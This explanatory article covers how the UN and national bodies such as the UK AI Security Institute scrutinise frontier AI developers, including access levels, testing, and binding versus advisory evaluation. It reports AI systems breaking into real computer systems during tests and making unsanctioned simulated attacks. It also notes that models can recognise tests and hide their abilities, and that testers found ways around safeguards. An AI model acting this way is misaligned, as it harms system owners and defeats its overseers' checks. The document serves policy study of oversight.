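# The United Nations and national governments as independent scrutineers of frontier AI developers' safety practices

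## What is being checked, and who does the checking

Independent scrutiny of frontier AI means that bodies outside the companies that build the most capable AI models check those companies' safety claims. A model is the trained program behind a product such as ChatGPT or Claude. The company that trains a model generally chooses which dangers to test for, runs most of the tests and writes the account that the public reads. Since 2023 several governments have set up technical bodies to test models themselves, and some legislatures have put parts of the process into law. On 23 November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked member states to develop a worldwide framework for AI risk within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

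A scrutineer is an outside body that checks a developer's safety claims and reports what it finds. It may be a government laboratory, a regulator, an intelligence agency, a private auditor or, in principle, an organ of the United Nations.

### The developers and what they publish

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. The cutoff is a matter of convention. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, counts a system as frontier if it trails the best by no more than a year. A reasonable working list is the nine companies graded in the *AI Safety Index* (2026), which the US nonprofit Future of Life Institute publishes twice a year. Five are American-owned (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI), three are Chinese (Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and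 Z.ai) and one, Mistral, is French. The index's expert reviewers gave none of them an overall grade above C+.

The wider field is nearly as concentrated. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) reports that US institutions produced 59 notable models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13, and that 91% of notable models came from the private sector. A scrutineer therefore has few companies to check, and most of them answer to the US or Chinese government.

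These companies make safety claims, which are statements that a model, or the way the company builds and guards it, keeps a named risk acceptably low. Many of these claims rest on a safety framework, the developer's published rules for which capabilities count as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) summarises a version of OpenAI's framework with two levels. A model that could amplify existing routes to severe harm ranks as "High" and needs extra safeguards and security controls. A model that could open unprecedented new routes ranks as "Critical", and OpenAI is to halt further development until its protections meet a stricter standard. When a developer releases a new model, it usually also publishes a system card, or model card, which describes the company's evaluations (tests of what the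 model can do or how it behaves) and the safeguards it chose in response.

By the end of 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks, including Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index from the US model-testing nonprofit METR, listed Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) among the companies that had promised a framework in a 2024 industry pledge but had not yet published one. In mid-2026 the Future of Life Institute still found no published framework at Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek, and it urged Mistral to publish a full one.

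The existing frameworks commit developers to less than a reader might expect. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve against 65 weighted criteria, and the best earned about a third of the available marks. The low marks partly reflect the choice of criteria. But Bengio and colleagues point out that the frameworks typically lack explicit quantitative limits on risk, of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. They add that outsiders have done little so far to check whether companies follow their frameworks, because most of the documents are recent, public information is scarce and no standard external audit exists.

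The United Nations panel reached a similar view of the whole arrangement. Developers set their own risk thresholds and largely design their own safety tests, and government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share. Assurance therefore depends on what the panel calls "developer goodwill". The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, co-chairs the UN panel and is one of Brundage's many co-authors, so agreement among these three sources is somewhat weaker evidence than three separate opinions would be.

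### Capabilities, safeguards and conduct

Outside evaluators can check, among other things, a model's capabilities and its safeguards. Capabilities are what the model can do at its best, for instance whether it can find and exploit a software flaw without human help. Safeguards restrict users' access to those capabilities, and include training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering inputs and outputs, and monitoring suspicious accounts. Evaluators sometimes switch safeguards off to measure capabilities. They can also leave them on and see how much effort it takes to get around them, for instance by rephrasing a request or breaking it into harmless-looking pieces. The same model can therefore give an alarming result in one test and a reassuring result in another, and both can be right.

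Conduct is what the company does, including how well it protects the model from theft and intrusion, how its own staff use the model before release, whether it reports incidents, and whether it keeps its own rules. Checking conduct calls for an audit, which compares a developer's records, procedures and behaviour with a stated standard. Much of the evidence cannot be obtained by testing the model. For example, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute could not establish which body inside Google DeepMind can halt a deployment independently of the executives, and they could not have found out by prompting Google's models.

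Claude Mythos Preview illustrates the difference. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 and planned to release it only to a limited number of companies, because it said the model could enable dangerous cyberattacks. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested that ability. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos improved on earlier models in capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden string, and improved significantly in simulated attacks that take many steps.

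A handful of people in a private online forum had been using Anthropic's Mythos model without permission since the day of the announcement, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). They got in partly because one of them worked for a third-party contractor (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's systems (Arab News, *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports*, 2026). Bloomberg, which relied on documents and one unnamed person, reported that the group had not used Mythos for cybersecurity, so the episode may have done little harm.

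The British results could not have warned of it, though, because the model's scores would have been the same if every vendor account had been secure. To find the weakness, a scrutineer would have needed the list of vendors with access, their login records and the terms on which Anthropic let them in. The high scores made those records more important. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error to treat a test of one component as if it settled the risk from the whole organisation. They argue that harm can arise even from a model that never leaves the company. Several of them work for organisations that test or certify products and might gain from a market in audits, but the Mythos case supports them on this point.

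The boundaries are not always clear, and a capability test can also produce evidence about conduct. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were running without cyber safeguards so that evaluators could measure their capabilities, and a misconfigured third-party test environment let them reach the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes such incidents both to "a failure of operational security" and to faults in the models' own behaviour, such as a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

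### Five steps of scrutiny

Whatever its object, scrutiny that is to change anything has to get through five steps.

1. Obtain access. The scrutineer needs the model, the company's records or its staff. Pre-release access is use of a model by an outside evaluator before the developer releases it. With black-box access the evaluator can only send the model inputs and read its outputs; white-box access opens up its internal workings as well.
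2. Test. The scrutineer runs evaluations on the model or audits the company. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is probably under test, complicates this step, since the model may then behave differently from how it would in ordinary use.
3. Judge against a standard. A score means little until someone has settled how high is too high. The standard may come from the developer's own framework, from industry practice or from a statute.
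4. Publish. The scrutineer makes its finding public, in full or with sensitive details removed.
5. Compel. An authority with legal power makes the developer change, delay or withdraw the model.

A scrutineer that uses the developer's own framework as its standard can establish only whether the company follows that framework, and a company that falls short can rewrite it. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause unilaterally as their models approached agreed danger lines. Some made the pledge depend on what competitors do. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to measure companies against applicable regulations and the industry's best practice as well as their own policies.

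The last step separates advisory evaluations from binding ones. A developer is free to ignore the result of an advisory evaluation, but the result of a binding one can legally oblige it to change, delay or withdraw a model. A body that can obtain access, test, judge and publish, but cannot compel the developer either directly or through another authority, produces only advisory evaluations, however expert its staff. The testers need not hold the power to compel themselves, provided that the law connects their findings to an authority that does. A government could have excellent testers in one office and strong powers in another and still have no binding evaluation, if the second office has neither a duty nor a legal right to act on the first one's results.

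Advisory findings can still have consequences, although the developer decides whether to release a model. Customers, insurers and legislators may act on a published result, and a developer may delay a release out of prudence.

Many organisations perform only some of the steps. The Future of Life Institute judges developers and publishes its findings, but it doesn't test models in private. It relies on public material and a questionnaire, which five of the nine companies answered. An intelligence agency might test a model in depth and publish nothing. Brundage and colleagues observe that most outside assessment still relies on public information and public products, and that developers who grant more access tend to do so under individual contracts, which leave the developers considerable influence over the timing, scope and publication of the work.

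### The main bodies

An AI security institute, called a safety institute in some countries, is a government technical body that tests advanced AI models. The institutes work alongside regulators, an intelligence agency and a UN panel, all of which have quite different jobs.

| Body | What it is |
|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | A technical body within the British government that tests frontier models and publishes some of its results |
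| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | A centre in the Commerce Department's standards agency that evaluates models in cooperation with developers |
| US National Security Agency (NSA) | The American signals-intelligence agency, which can work with classified information about threats |
| EU AI Office | The part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act |
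| Cyberspace Administration of China | The Chinese internet regulator, which reviews many generative AI services before they open to the public |
| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Forty experts who assess the evidence on AI for member states and do not prescribe policy |
| International network of AI institutes | A forum in which government institutes from several countries compare and develop testing methods |

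### From Bletchley to Bridgetown

In November 2023 the British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, which opened with an agreement signed by 28 countries, according to eNCA's *UN chief leads calls for 'united' response to AI threats*. The leaders there also commissioned what became the *International AI Safety Report*. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, the pledge behind most of the published frameworks. Further summits followed in Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. Separately, the UN General Assembly established the scientific panel in 2025, and the panel issued its preliminary report in July 2026. Governments met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to UNRIC's *From AI to 'killer robots'* (2026). Guterres later noted that 111 of the participating countries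 had never before taken part in a discussion on AI, as allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports. By 20 November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed a call by Norway and Finland for control of frontier models, and 17 states and 10 developers had endorsed a separate French call. Three days later the UN and Barbados held the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety, where the organisers had planned no negotiated outcome. Guterres used the summit to call for talks on a common framework that would include shared approaches to testing and independent evaluation of advanced models. The UN technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said countries would use the framework to build up their own national safety infrastructure and that it is neither a treaty nor regulation, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace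 capacity to respond* (2026).

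## The arguments for and against public scrutiny

Guterres's call in Bridgetown for independent oversight rests on several arguments. Some justify a laboratory that publishes test results, while others justify a regulator that can stop a release.

### Why developers' own assurances may not be enough

The simplest argument for public scrutiny is that frontier developers can see far more of their own systems than anyone else can and also design most of the safety tests. Their safety claims are weak evidence if nobody else can check them. The public therefore needs an assessor outside the developers' control, and the United Nations panel notes that the public already has one for medicines and aircraft. Csernatoni (2026) adds in *Humanity’s Promethean Gap with AI* that the companies keep considerable power to define both the risks and the terms of their own scrutiny. According to Xinhua's *UN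 meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Security Council meeting in September that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe. He thereby accepted part of the burden of proof, but his standard leaves open who judges the evidence.

The best reply is that a disclosure law could correct the imbalance without any government testing. Anthropic took roughly this view until 2026 and supported state laws that make developers publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since changed his mind. His *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, calls for mandatory testing by a qualified third party and for a government power to block a model's release. Even under a better-enforced disclosure law, a company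 could disclose only the results of tests it chose to run.

Competition gives a reason for doubt even when developers are honest. A company that releases early wins customers and investment, so one that spends another month on tests loses ground unless a rule binds its competitors too. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, warns that commercial incentives can set off a race to the bottom in his own industry. In a November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he writes that control over a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees about the incentives but asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public.

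Amodei earlier hoped that companies would compete on safety in a "race to the top". Buyers can reward the safer model only if they can tell which one it is, so even this kind of competition requires some outside check. But publishing test scores would not remove the reward for releasing early. Only an authority that could delay every competitor would do that, so the competition argument supports binding evaluation much more strongly than advisory evaluation.

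In September 2026 Guterres applied similar reasoning to promises to slow down, saying that voluntary pauses would not solve the problem if they were isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). A made-up example with two developers shows how verification could help. Suppose each scores 3 if both pause and 1 if both carry on. A developer that pauses alone scores 0, and one that carries on alone scores 2. If *p* is the probability that the rival is really pausing, then pausing is worth 3*p* on average and carrying on is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*. Pausing is the better choice only when *p* is above one half, so an inspector who makes each developer more confident that the other is pausing could lead both to pause.

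If carrying on alone instead scores 4, because the winner takes the market, then carrying on is worth 1 + 3*p*, which is more than 3*p* however trustworthy the rival is. Inspection can remove mistrust, but a developer that would gain by cheating must also face a penalty.

The harm may fall on people who never agreed to the risk. In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability, a system running OpenAI's models broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In September, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics database, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Guterres argues that a government's first responsibility is to protect its citizens, including from threats from AI.

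An opponent can answer that societies often leave such harms to the courts, which award damages afterwards rather than approving products in advance. But damages would mean little after a disaster that cost more than the company could pay, and a victim can sue only after finding out who is responsible. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, notes that Hugging Face discovered and stopped the break-in, and that OpenAI took another five days to trace it to one of its own tests. This delay also weakens at least the strongest form of the information argument, because during those five days the developer knew less than the victim about what its system had done.

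Finally, governments know some things that developers do not. The danger of a hacking tool depends on which networks are weak and who is trying to break into them, and intelligence agencies keep much of that knowledge secret. A US executive order of June 2026 uses a classified benchmark of cyber capability to define the models it covers. Such knowledge is a good reason for governments to take part in testing, but it does not justify accepting their findings on trust, and a company cannot easily contest a finding when it cannot see the grounds for it.

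### Staff, speed and the cost of delay

The capacity objection shares the information argument's premise but draws the opposite conclusion. If developers understand their systems far better than anyone else, officials who review those systems will often misjudge them, and a bad ruling may do more damage than none. Amodei concedes much of this, though he wants regulation. He credits the economist Friedrich Hayek with the point that regulators often lack the information to weigh complicated economic trade-offs. He also cites the Collingridge dilemma, which is that people can rarely foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. The United Nations panel reports that most governments, even in advanced economies, lack the technical staff to understand rapid changes in AI and adapt their rules.

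Jake Taylor helped to set up the US government's AI safety effort in 2023 and now runs an AI company. By his account, a consortium of more than 200 organisations worked well, but the small testing team lacked the money and access to work inside the frontier companies. He says that gap remains. He draws the opposite conclusion from the sceptics and wants Congress to pay for teams that work alongside developers and test at each stage, as chip factories measure wafers throughout production and not only at the end.

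A government can fix a staff shortage if it chooses to, and the British institute's work on Mythos suggests that a state can assemble a competent team for at least one kind of risk. Keeping up with the pace of development is harder. Taylor describes current evaluation as largely a final inspection of a process that ships every six months, whereas Amodei thinks Congress can take several years to act. A writer in Lawfare adds that many state and federal proposals treat AI as a static technology, so their definitions may not fit later models. Legislators could reduce the problem by writing the duty to submit to testing into law and letting an agency revise the tests, but this would give the agency more discretion and make the worry about abuse of power more serious.

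US officials put more weight on the harm to innovation. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said at the New Delhi summit in February 2026 that policy focused on safety and "speculative risks" inhibits competition, entrenches incumbents and isolates developing countries from the AI economy (Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said in June that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reports that Trump told the General Assembly in September that he would not "stifle growth" of something bigger than the industrial revolution. Industry is divided. Executives linked to Anthropic,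 OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to continue at full speed, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

One argument against public scrutiny is that each month of review keeps a useful product from people who would benefit from it. The other is that compliance costs about the same whatever a company's size, so it burdens small companies most and leaves the market to large ones. When Anthropic proposed mandatory testing in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of trying to lock in its own dominance.

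Anthropic's proposal covers only models above a threshold of computing power, so it would exempt a start-up that builds products on somebody else's model. This answers the complaint for most small companies, but not for a well-funded newcomer trying to reach the frontier, which would face a burden that the incumbents had already learned to manage.

Delay does more harm the longer a review takes, which makes Amodei's own comparisons somewhat awkward. He offers cars, aeroplanes and drugs as models for regulating AI, but later in the same essay he complains that a new drug typically spends seven to eight years in the regulatory pipeline and says AI will overwhelm the system unless governments reform it. He reconciles the two by saying he worries about slow regulation mainly for the products AI helps to create, and less for AI itself. Still, a developer that replaces its models every few months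 could not use a review that lasted even one year. The comparison with medicine supports independent testing, but AI would need a far quicker procedure.

In his speech, Kratsios also named a lack of trust as one of two main limits on American use of AI, and said that frameworks to safeguard the public interest are necessary to earn that trust. He meant rules for particular uses and protections for groups such as children and workers, not tests of frontier models. But if credible testing also made customers more willing to use AI, the trade-off between safety and growth would be smaller than he suggests.

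Testing also creates a security risk, because it gives more people access to the model. A thief who copied a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make the model work, could run it without the developer monitoring its use. Each outside organisation with access adds staff, accounts and computers that an intruder might exploit. For example, the people who used Mythos without permission got in partly through a third-party contractor.

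The security risk an evaluation adds depends on the access it needs. An evaluator with black-box access never holds the model's weights, but some promising methods need white-box access. The United Nations panel gives the example of a classifier, trained on a model's internal activity, that predicts whether the model is being honest. A government that demands such access has to protect it at least as well as the developer does, or the evaluation may itself put the weights at risk.

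### False confidence and the abuse of power

One argument against public scrutiny is that a well-meant official assurance could leave people less safe than silence would. If a government tests a model and announces that it has found no serious danger, customers may take the announcement for a guarantee, relax their own precautions and give the model more authority than they otherwise would. Yet the tests will have covered only some dangers, and some models can recognise a test and hide what they can do.

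The objection about false confidence is strong against a bare pass or fail but weaker against the kind of report Taylor proposes, which would state what a system does reliably, where it fails and how much remains unmeasured. Developers' own assurances also create false confidence, and they would continue without government scrutiny.

Fuller publication may show an adversary what to evade. Taylor replies that cryptographers settled this question decades ago, noting that the algorithms that protect US federal systems are public and that people trust the standards because experts developed them in the open. The comparison is limited because a good cipher stays secure when the attacker knows its design, while a model trained on the test questions may pass for that reason alone. The United Nations panel notes that evaluators increasingly keep their test data private to prevent this. An agency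 could publish its methods and results but withhold the questions.

Recent evidence supports the fear that officials will abuse their power over AI. The argument is that officials do not always use powers for their stated purpose, and could block a model to punish its maker or help a rival. Kratsios warned in New Delhi that risk-focused policy increases the danger of "tyrannical control". Amodei disagrees with him about regulation but shares some of the worry. He writes that too much state power leads to tyranny, and he fears that governments could use AI to infer the private details of every citizen's life.

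On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by shutting both models down for everyone. It restored public access to Fable 5 on 30 June. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) traces the order to security researchers at Amazon, who had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards. Amazon's chief executive passed the finding to the Treasury secretary. It is unclear whether anyone else had validated it, and Anthropic said the department's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Some observers suspected retaliation, because the company was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on the use of its models. An Anthropic customer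 sued, arguing that the government had exceeded its legal authority.

Rasser sees the episode as a reason to create a government review agency, though it could also be read as proof that governments should have less power over AI. The government took two leading models offline without such an agency, using export law and an untested claim from another company. He thinks the lack of a trusted process left the government exposed to private influence. He proposes that Congress create the agency by statute, with specific emergency powers and safeguards against capture.

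He is right that refusing to create an agency does not prevent abuse. But a standing agency could also make blocking a model routine, and a hostile administration might appoint its leaders. The risk of abuse would depend largely on how narrowly the law defined the agency's power. Anthropic's proposal limits that power to four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. It also calls for protection against political favouritism. If the law required the agency to give reasons and let a court review them quickly, the agency would probably be harder to misuse than the export rules were in June.

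### A government body or a private evaluator

Someone could support outside checks on AI developers and still oppose government involvement. METR and other private evaluators have technical staff, can change their tests without waiting for a legislature, and have no power to punish a company for its politics. However, they usually need the developer's permission to test its models, and a developer that dislikes an evaluator's report may deny it access to the next model.

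Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a more formal private arrangement. As Taylor describes it, the frontier companies would fund a standards body, which would test models that they volunteered up to thirty days before release. Hassabis bases the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which the American brokerage industry polices itself. Taylor objects that this would put the measurement inside the institutions being measured. Another weakness of the comparison is that the authority is much less voluntary than the body Hassabis proposes, since American brokers that deal with the public generally have to join it and a federal regulator supervises it. The White House nevertheless supports self-regulation. According to The Brussels Times, Trump brought together leading executives in September 2026, and they signed an agreement that focused mainly on self-regulation.

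Amodei would accept testing either by a government agency or through what he calls "regulatory markets", in which the government authorises and inspects private testing organisations. In both cases the government could block a release. Regulatory markets would draw on private skill and speed, though developers might choose a lenient evaluator.

Public bodies may be necessary even if officials are no better at testing than METR. Unlike a private evaluator, a government can legally compel a reluctant developer to give it access. It also has classified information that private evaluators see only if a government shares it. Voters and courts can hold a government responsible for what it does with the results.

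### The United Nations or a few capable states

A national institute answers to its own government, but most users of frontier models live elsewhere. Kratsios told the New Delhi summit that more than three quarters of the billion people on the leading American AI platforms are outside the United States. The United Nations panel observes that most member states depend on systems they cannot build, inspect or audit. It also cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions on AI governance.

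The legitimacy argument is that people who bear a risk should have some say in how others check it. Most countries bear the risks of frontier AI but have almost no say. The UN can bring all of them together on formally equal terms, so it should have a part in the checking. Guterres made this case to the Security Council in November, when he called AI a question of who gets to shape, oversee and benefit from it, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). In September, a coalition of twenty nations, including Germany and Canada but not the United States, had called for a global oversight body, according to Hallas's *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI* (2026). The French president, Emmanuel Macron, made a more national version of the argument to the General Assembly, saying that countries must build the capacity to audit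 models and not depend on "a handful of private actors", according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

Wide membership could also improve testing. The United Nations panel reports that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little digital text than in English, and that safeguards may not fit local habits. Its example is a scam in East Africa that uses mobile money and a local language, which an institute in Washington or London has little reason to look for. A foreign buyer might also want a second opinion because the US government both tests American AI and promotes its export.

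Kratsios rejects the idea of a UN scrutineer. In New Delhi he described international efforts on AI as either "purely symbolic" or a sacrifice of national self-determination, and in September 2026 he warned the Security Council against a "drift toward global governance". In effect, he argues that a UN scrutineer without power would be pointless and one with power would override national governments. Gill, the UN's technology envoy, had answered a similar American attack a year earlier by saying that regulation stays in sovereign jurisdictions while the UN provides platforms for cooperation (NBC News's *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly* (2025)). This concedes that a UN body would have no binding power, but it does not make the UN's work symbolic, because a national regulator can act on a finding that the UN cannot enforce.

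The objection that the UN lacks competence and speed is harder to answer. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), though mostly favourable, acknowledges that the inclusiveness that makes the UN legitimate also makes it hard for countries to agree on more than the minimum all of them will accept. The Global Dialogue met in July 2026 and is due to meet again in May 2027, and Taylor estimates that developers will have released at least one new generation of models in between. A commentary from the Stimson Center, a US research organisation, says that many UN procedures date from the era of telegrams. Testing also requires scarce experts and access to companies that are mostly American or Chinese, and the UN is unlikely to get much access to either group without the consent of their governments.

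A few capable states could start sooner, and to some extent they have. The US government opposes global frameworks but still discusses coordinated responses to certain security threats with its allies, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). It has also made a narrow deal with China on AI incidents. However, the capable states do not form a single group. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, headquartered in China and without the United States, as Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026) describes. Rival groups might each approve their own members' models, and a country that belonged to neither would have to choose which group's approval to trust.

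Dividing the work has some support. At the Security Council meeting in September, Altman called for common international standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, and Amodei called for evaluation and verification systems that would let states assess frontier models. Many countries could agree on the methods while a few well-staffed institutes ran the tests and shared the results. Countries without testers would learn more than they do now but would still depend on the testing states to report findings that embarrassed those states' own companies.

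## How government evaluators get access to models

Even governments with good testers depend on AI companies, most of them American, for access to models. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), for example, has tested frontier models before release for almost three years, but it has no legal right to see any of them.

### The UK AI Security Institute

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, established the UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023, and it became a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). It began testing unreleased models within about three months. By May 2024, according to its work log, AISI had more than 30 technical researchers and had announced an office in San Francisco. In February 2025 the technology secretary renamed it the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025)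 told a Commons committee that the new name better reflected its focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud. Bloomberg calls it the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

Parliament has never given the AI Security Institute powers to match. Asked in Parliament in July 2025 whether it would get them, the minister Feryal Clark replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). That approach does not cover models that are not yet available in Britain.

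In June 2026, a peer told the House of Lords that AISI had found ways around the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos models before their launch, including some that could yield instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had gone ahead with the release regardless. The peer wanted AISI to have the power to delay or prevent a launch. The minister confirmed that AISI had tested the models before launch, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. The peer did not say whether Anthropic had fixed the weaknesses first.

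In November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* listed ten gaps, two of which were the lack of statutory powers for model access and the lack of a "power to stop".

### The terms of access

No law entitles AISI to access a model, so it has to reach an agreement with each developer. OpenAI and Anthropic both describe their agreements with AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, as voluntary. AISI also signed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and announced a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026. Without an agreement, AISI can test only models that the public can use or download. It has tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which are open-weight, meaning their developers publish the weights. Anyone can examine such a model as deeply as they like, but only after its release, and nobody can recall the copies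 by then.

The developer then decides which version to supply. Before a release, this is often a snapshot, a copy saved at one point in development. AISI used snapshots of Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 to test whether the models would sabotage safety research. If the developer trains the model further after the snapshot, the results may not hold for the released model, so an evaluator needs to know what has changed.

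The version evaluators test also depends on which safeguards are running. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI tested it without its cyber classifiers, separate programs that detect and block prohibited uses, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). AISI also tested GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards disabled for *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

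An evaluation's results depend partly on how much time and computing the evaluator may use. AISI has found that raising the cap on an agent's computing changes both its measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve. A developer that allows only a few days or a small quota of queries could therefore get a lower capability score without interfering in the test.

Testing safeguards takes even longer. AISI began attacking OpenAI's protections against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through two product releases, in July and August. The testers would probe a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and the testers would try again. A fixed period, such as the 30-day window in the US government's scheme, suits a single measurement better than this kind of repeated testing.

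An evaluator also has to keep the weaknesses it finds secret from attackers, and it can withhold the developer's name as well. In December 2026 AISI published results for a model code-named DERWENT without naming its developer, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. Readers could compare the model with others but could not ask its developer what it planned to do about the result.

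The results can go to the developer, the government and the public, though not always at the same time or in the same detail. According to the *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, the British government uses AISI's published findings to inform policy and guide its work with developers. In September 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI themselves described the weaknesses that AISI had found in their safeguards, and AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* referred readers to the companies' own posts for the details.

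AISI also publishes unwelcome results under its own name. It reported that GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The report came out on 28 September 2026, more than three weeks after OpenAI released the model, so it was too late to inform customers' first decisions about using it.

### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) gave the first full statement of why the depth of access matters. At the time, outside auditors of the leading models mostly had black-box access. The paper compared this with white-box access and with "outside-the-box" access, which covers a company's documents, code, training data and internal test results. It concluded that both allow much more scrutiny than black-box access alone, and that auditors should disclose the access they had,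 because readers need to know it to interpret the results properly.

Current practice has added some intermediate levels.

| Access | What the evaluator gets | What the evaluator can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The inputs and outputs of the model | How the model behaves on the inputs tried |
| Safeguards removed | A version that does not refuse, or that runs without filters | Roughly what the underlying model can do |
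| Visible reasoning | The text a model writes while working on a task | Some evidence of why it acted as it did |
| White-box | Weights and internal activity, and often the chance to retrain the model | Whether it has abilities or tendencies that ordinary prompts do not bring out |
| Documents and staff | Design papers, test records, known weaknesses and interviews | Whether the company's account is accurate, and where to test next |

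Suppose that in a black-box test, an evaluator sends a model 3,000 prompts drawn at random from ordinary use and gets no dangerous answers. If the true failure rate were one in 1,000, the chance of this result would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%. The evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate on such prompts is below about one in 1,000. But the calculation sets no limit on how often the model fails on prompts unlike those in the sample, such as ones an attacker might choose.

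White-box access makes it easier to search for unusual prompts that cause failures. The evaluator can calculate how a small change to each part of the input would alter the output, and use the results to guide the search instead of guessing. The evaluator can also retrain the model briefly on a few examples. If the model then performs a task it previously failed, it probably had most of the ability already. This is a useful check on a model that might be underperforming on purpose.

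*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access, the shallowest level, is the minimum for an informative audit because it supplies concrete evidence about the particular system under audit. It works whatever the system's internal design, shows how the system would behave in practice, and avoids some of the risks of deeper access. This is compatible with the case for white-box access. An evaluator who finds a pattern inside a model that seems to correspond to deception still has to run the model to learn how often it deceives its users.

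By 2025 the two companies were giving AISI much more than black-box access. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists access to unreleased safeguard prototypes, "helpful-only" models with certain guardrails removed, internal policy on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of its safety-monitoring models. OpenAI also switched off its system for banning suspicious accounts so that testing could continue. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes access to versions ranging from completely unprotected to fully guarded, and to documents on the safeguards' design and known weaknesses.

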